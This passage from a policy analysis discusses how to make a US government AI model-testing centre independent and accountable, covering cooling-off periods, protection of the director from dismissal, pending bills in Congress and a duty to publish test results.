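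A stricter cooling-off period would bar former officials from working for any developer for a time, but it would be expensive for recruits. A specialist who leaves a job paying $1 million a year for two years in government at $195,200 a year would give up about $1.6 million, and a further year without work would add another $1 million. The government could reduce this loss by paying former officials their government salary during the ban, which would cost much less than matching developers' pay. It could also limit the ban to companies whose models the official had helped to approve, but the study of patent examiners suggests that this would not prevent all leniency, because examiners also favoured firms that never hired them.

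Fixed terms for agency heads raise constitutional problems in the United States. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that let the president dismiss the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau only for specific reasons. The head of a centre that only tests models and publishes results might have a better claim to protection from dismissal, since such a centre exercises little government power. That claim would weaken if Congress also let the centre license auditors or block releases. An American body may therefore have to give up some independence to gain authority, unless Congress places it in the legislative branch, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment.

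Two proposals in Congress would give the centre a statutory mandate. The Great American AI Act draft would authorise $100 million for it, move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license and oversee private verifiers. Transformer reported in July that the draft's provision to override state laws had all but ended its chances in this Congress, and that its sponsors were trying to pass it in pieces. The more modest AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee considered in late June, would write the centre's existing work into law, raise its authorised funding to $20 million, and commission a study of whether to move it to another part of the Commerce Department or make it a separate agency within the department. Both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

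Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre from the Commerce Department to the Energy, Defense or State Department, because Commerce's main purpose is to promote economic growth. A new parent department would have its own priorities, however, and the White House could still intervene. A legal mandate would also need to protect the director's job, because a law that only listed the centre's tasks would not have helped Burns.

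A duty to publish would address this year's problems more directly. Congress could require the centre to publish its results within, say, 60 days of a model's release. A named official could withhold specific passages but would have to tell the relevant committees why. The centre would also have to list the tests it had run, because otherwise it could omit a whole subject, as Khanna says it did with Chinese propaganda. Officials could still avoid embarrassing results by not running the tests. Developers might share less with a centre that had to publish, so Congress would also need to give the centre a legal right of access.
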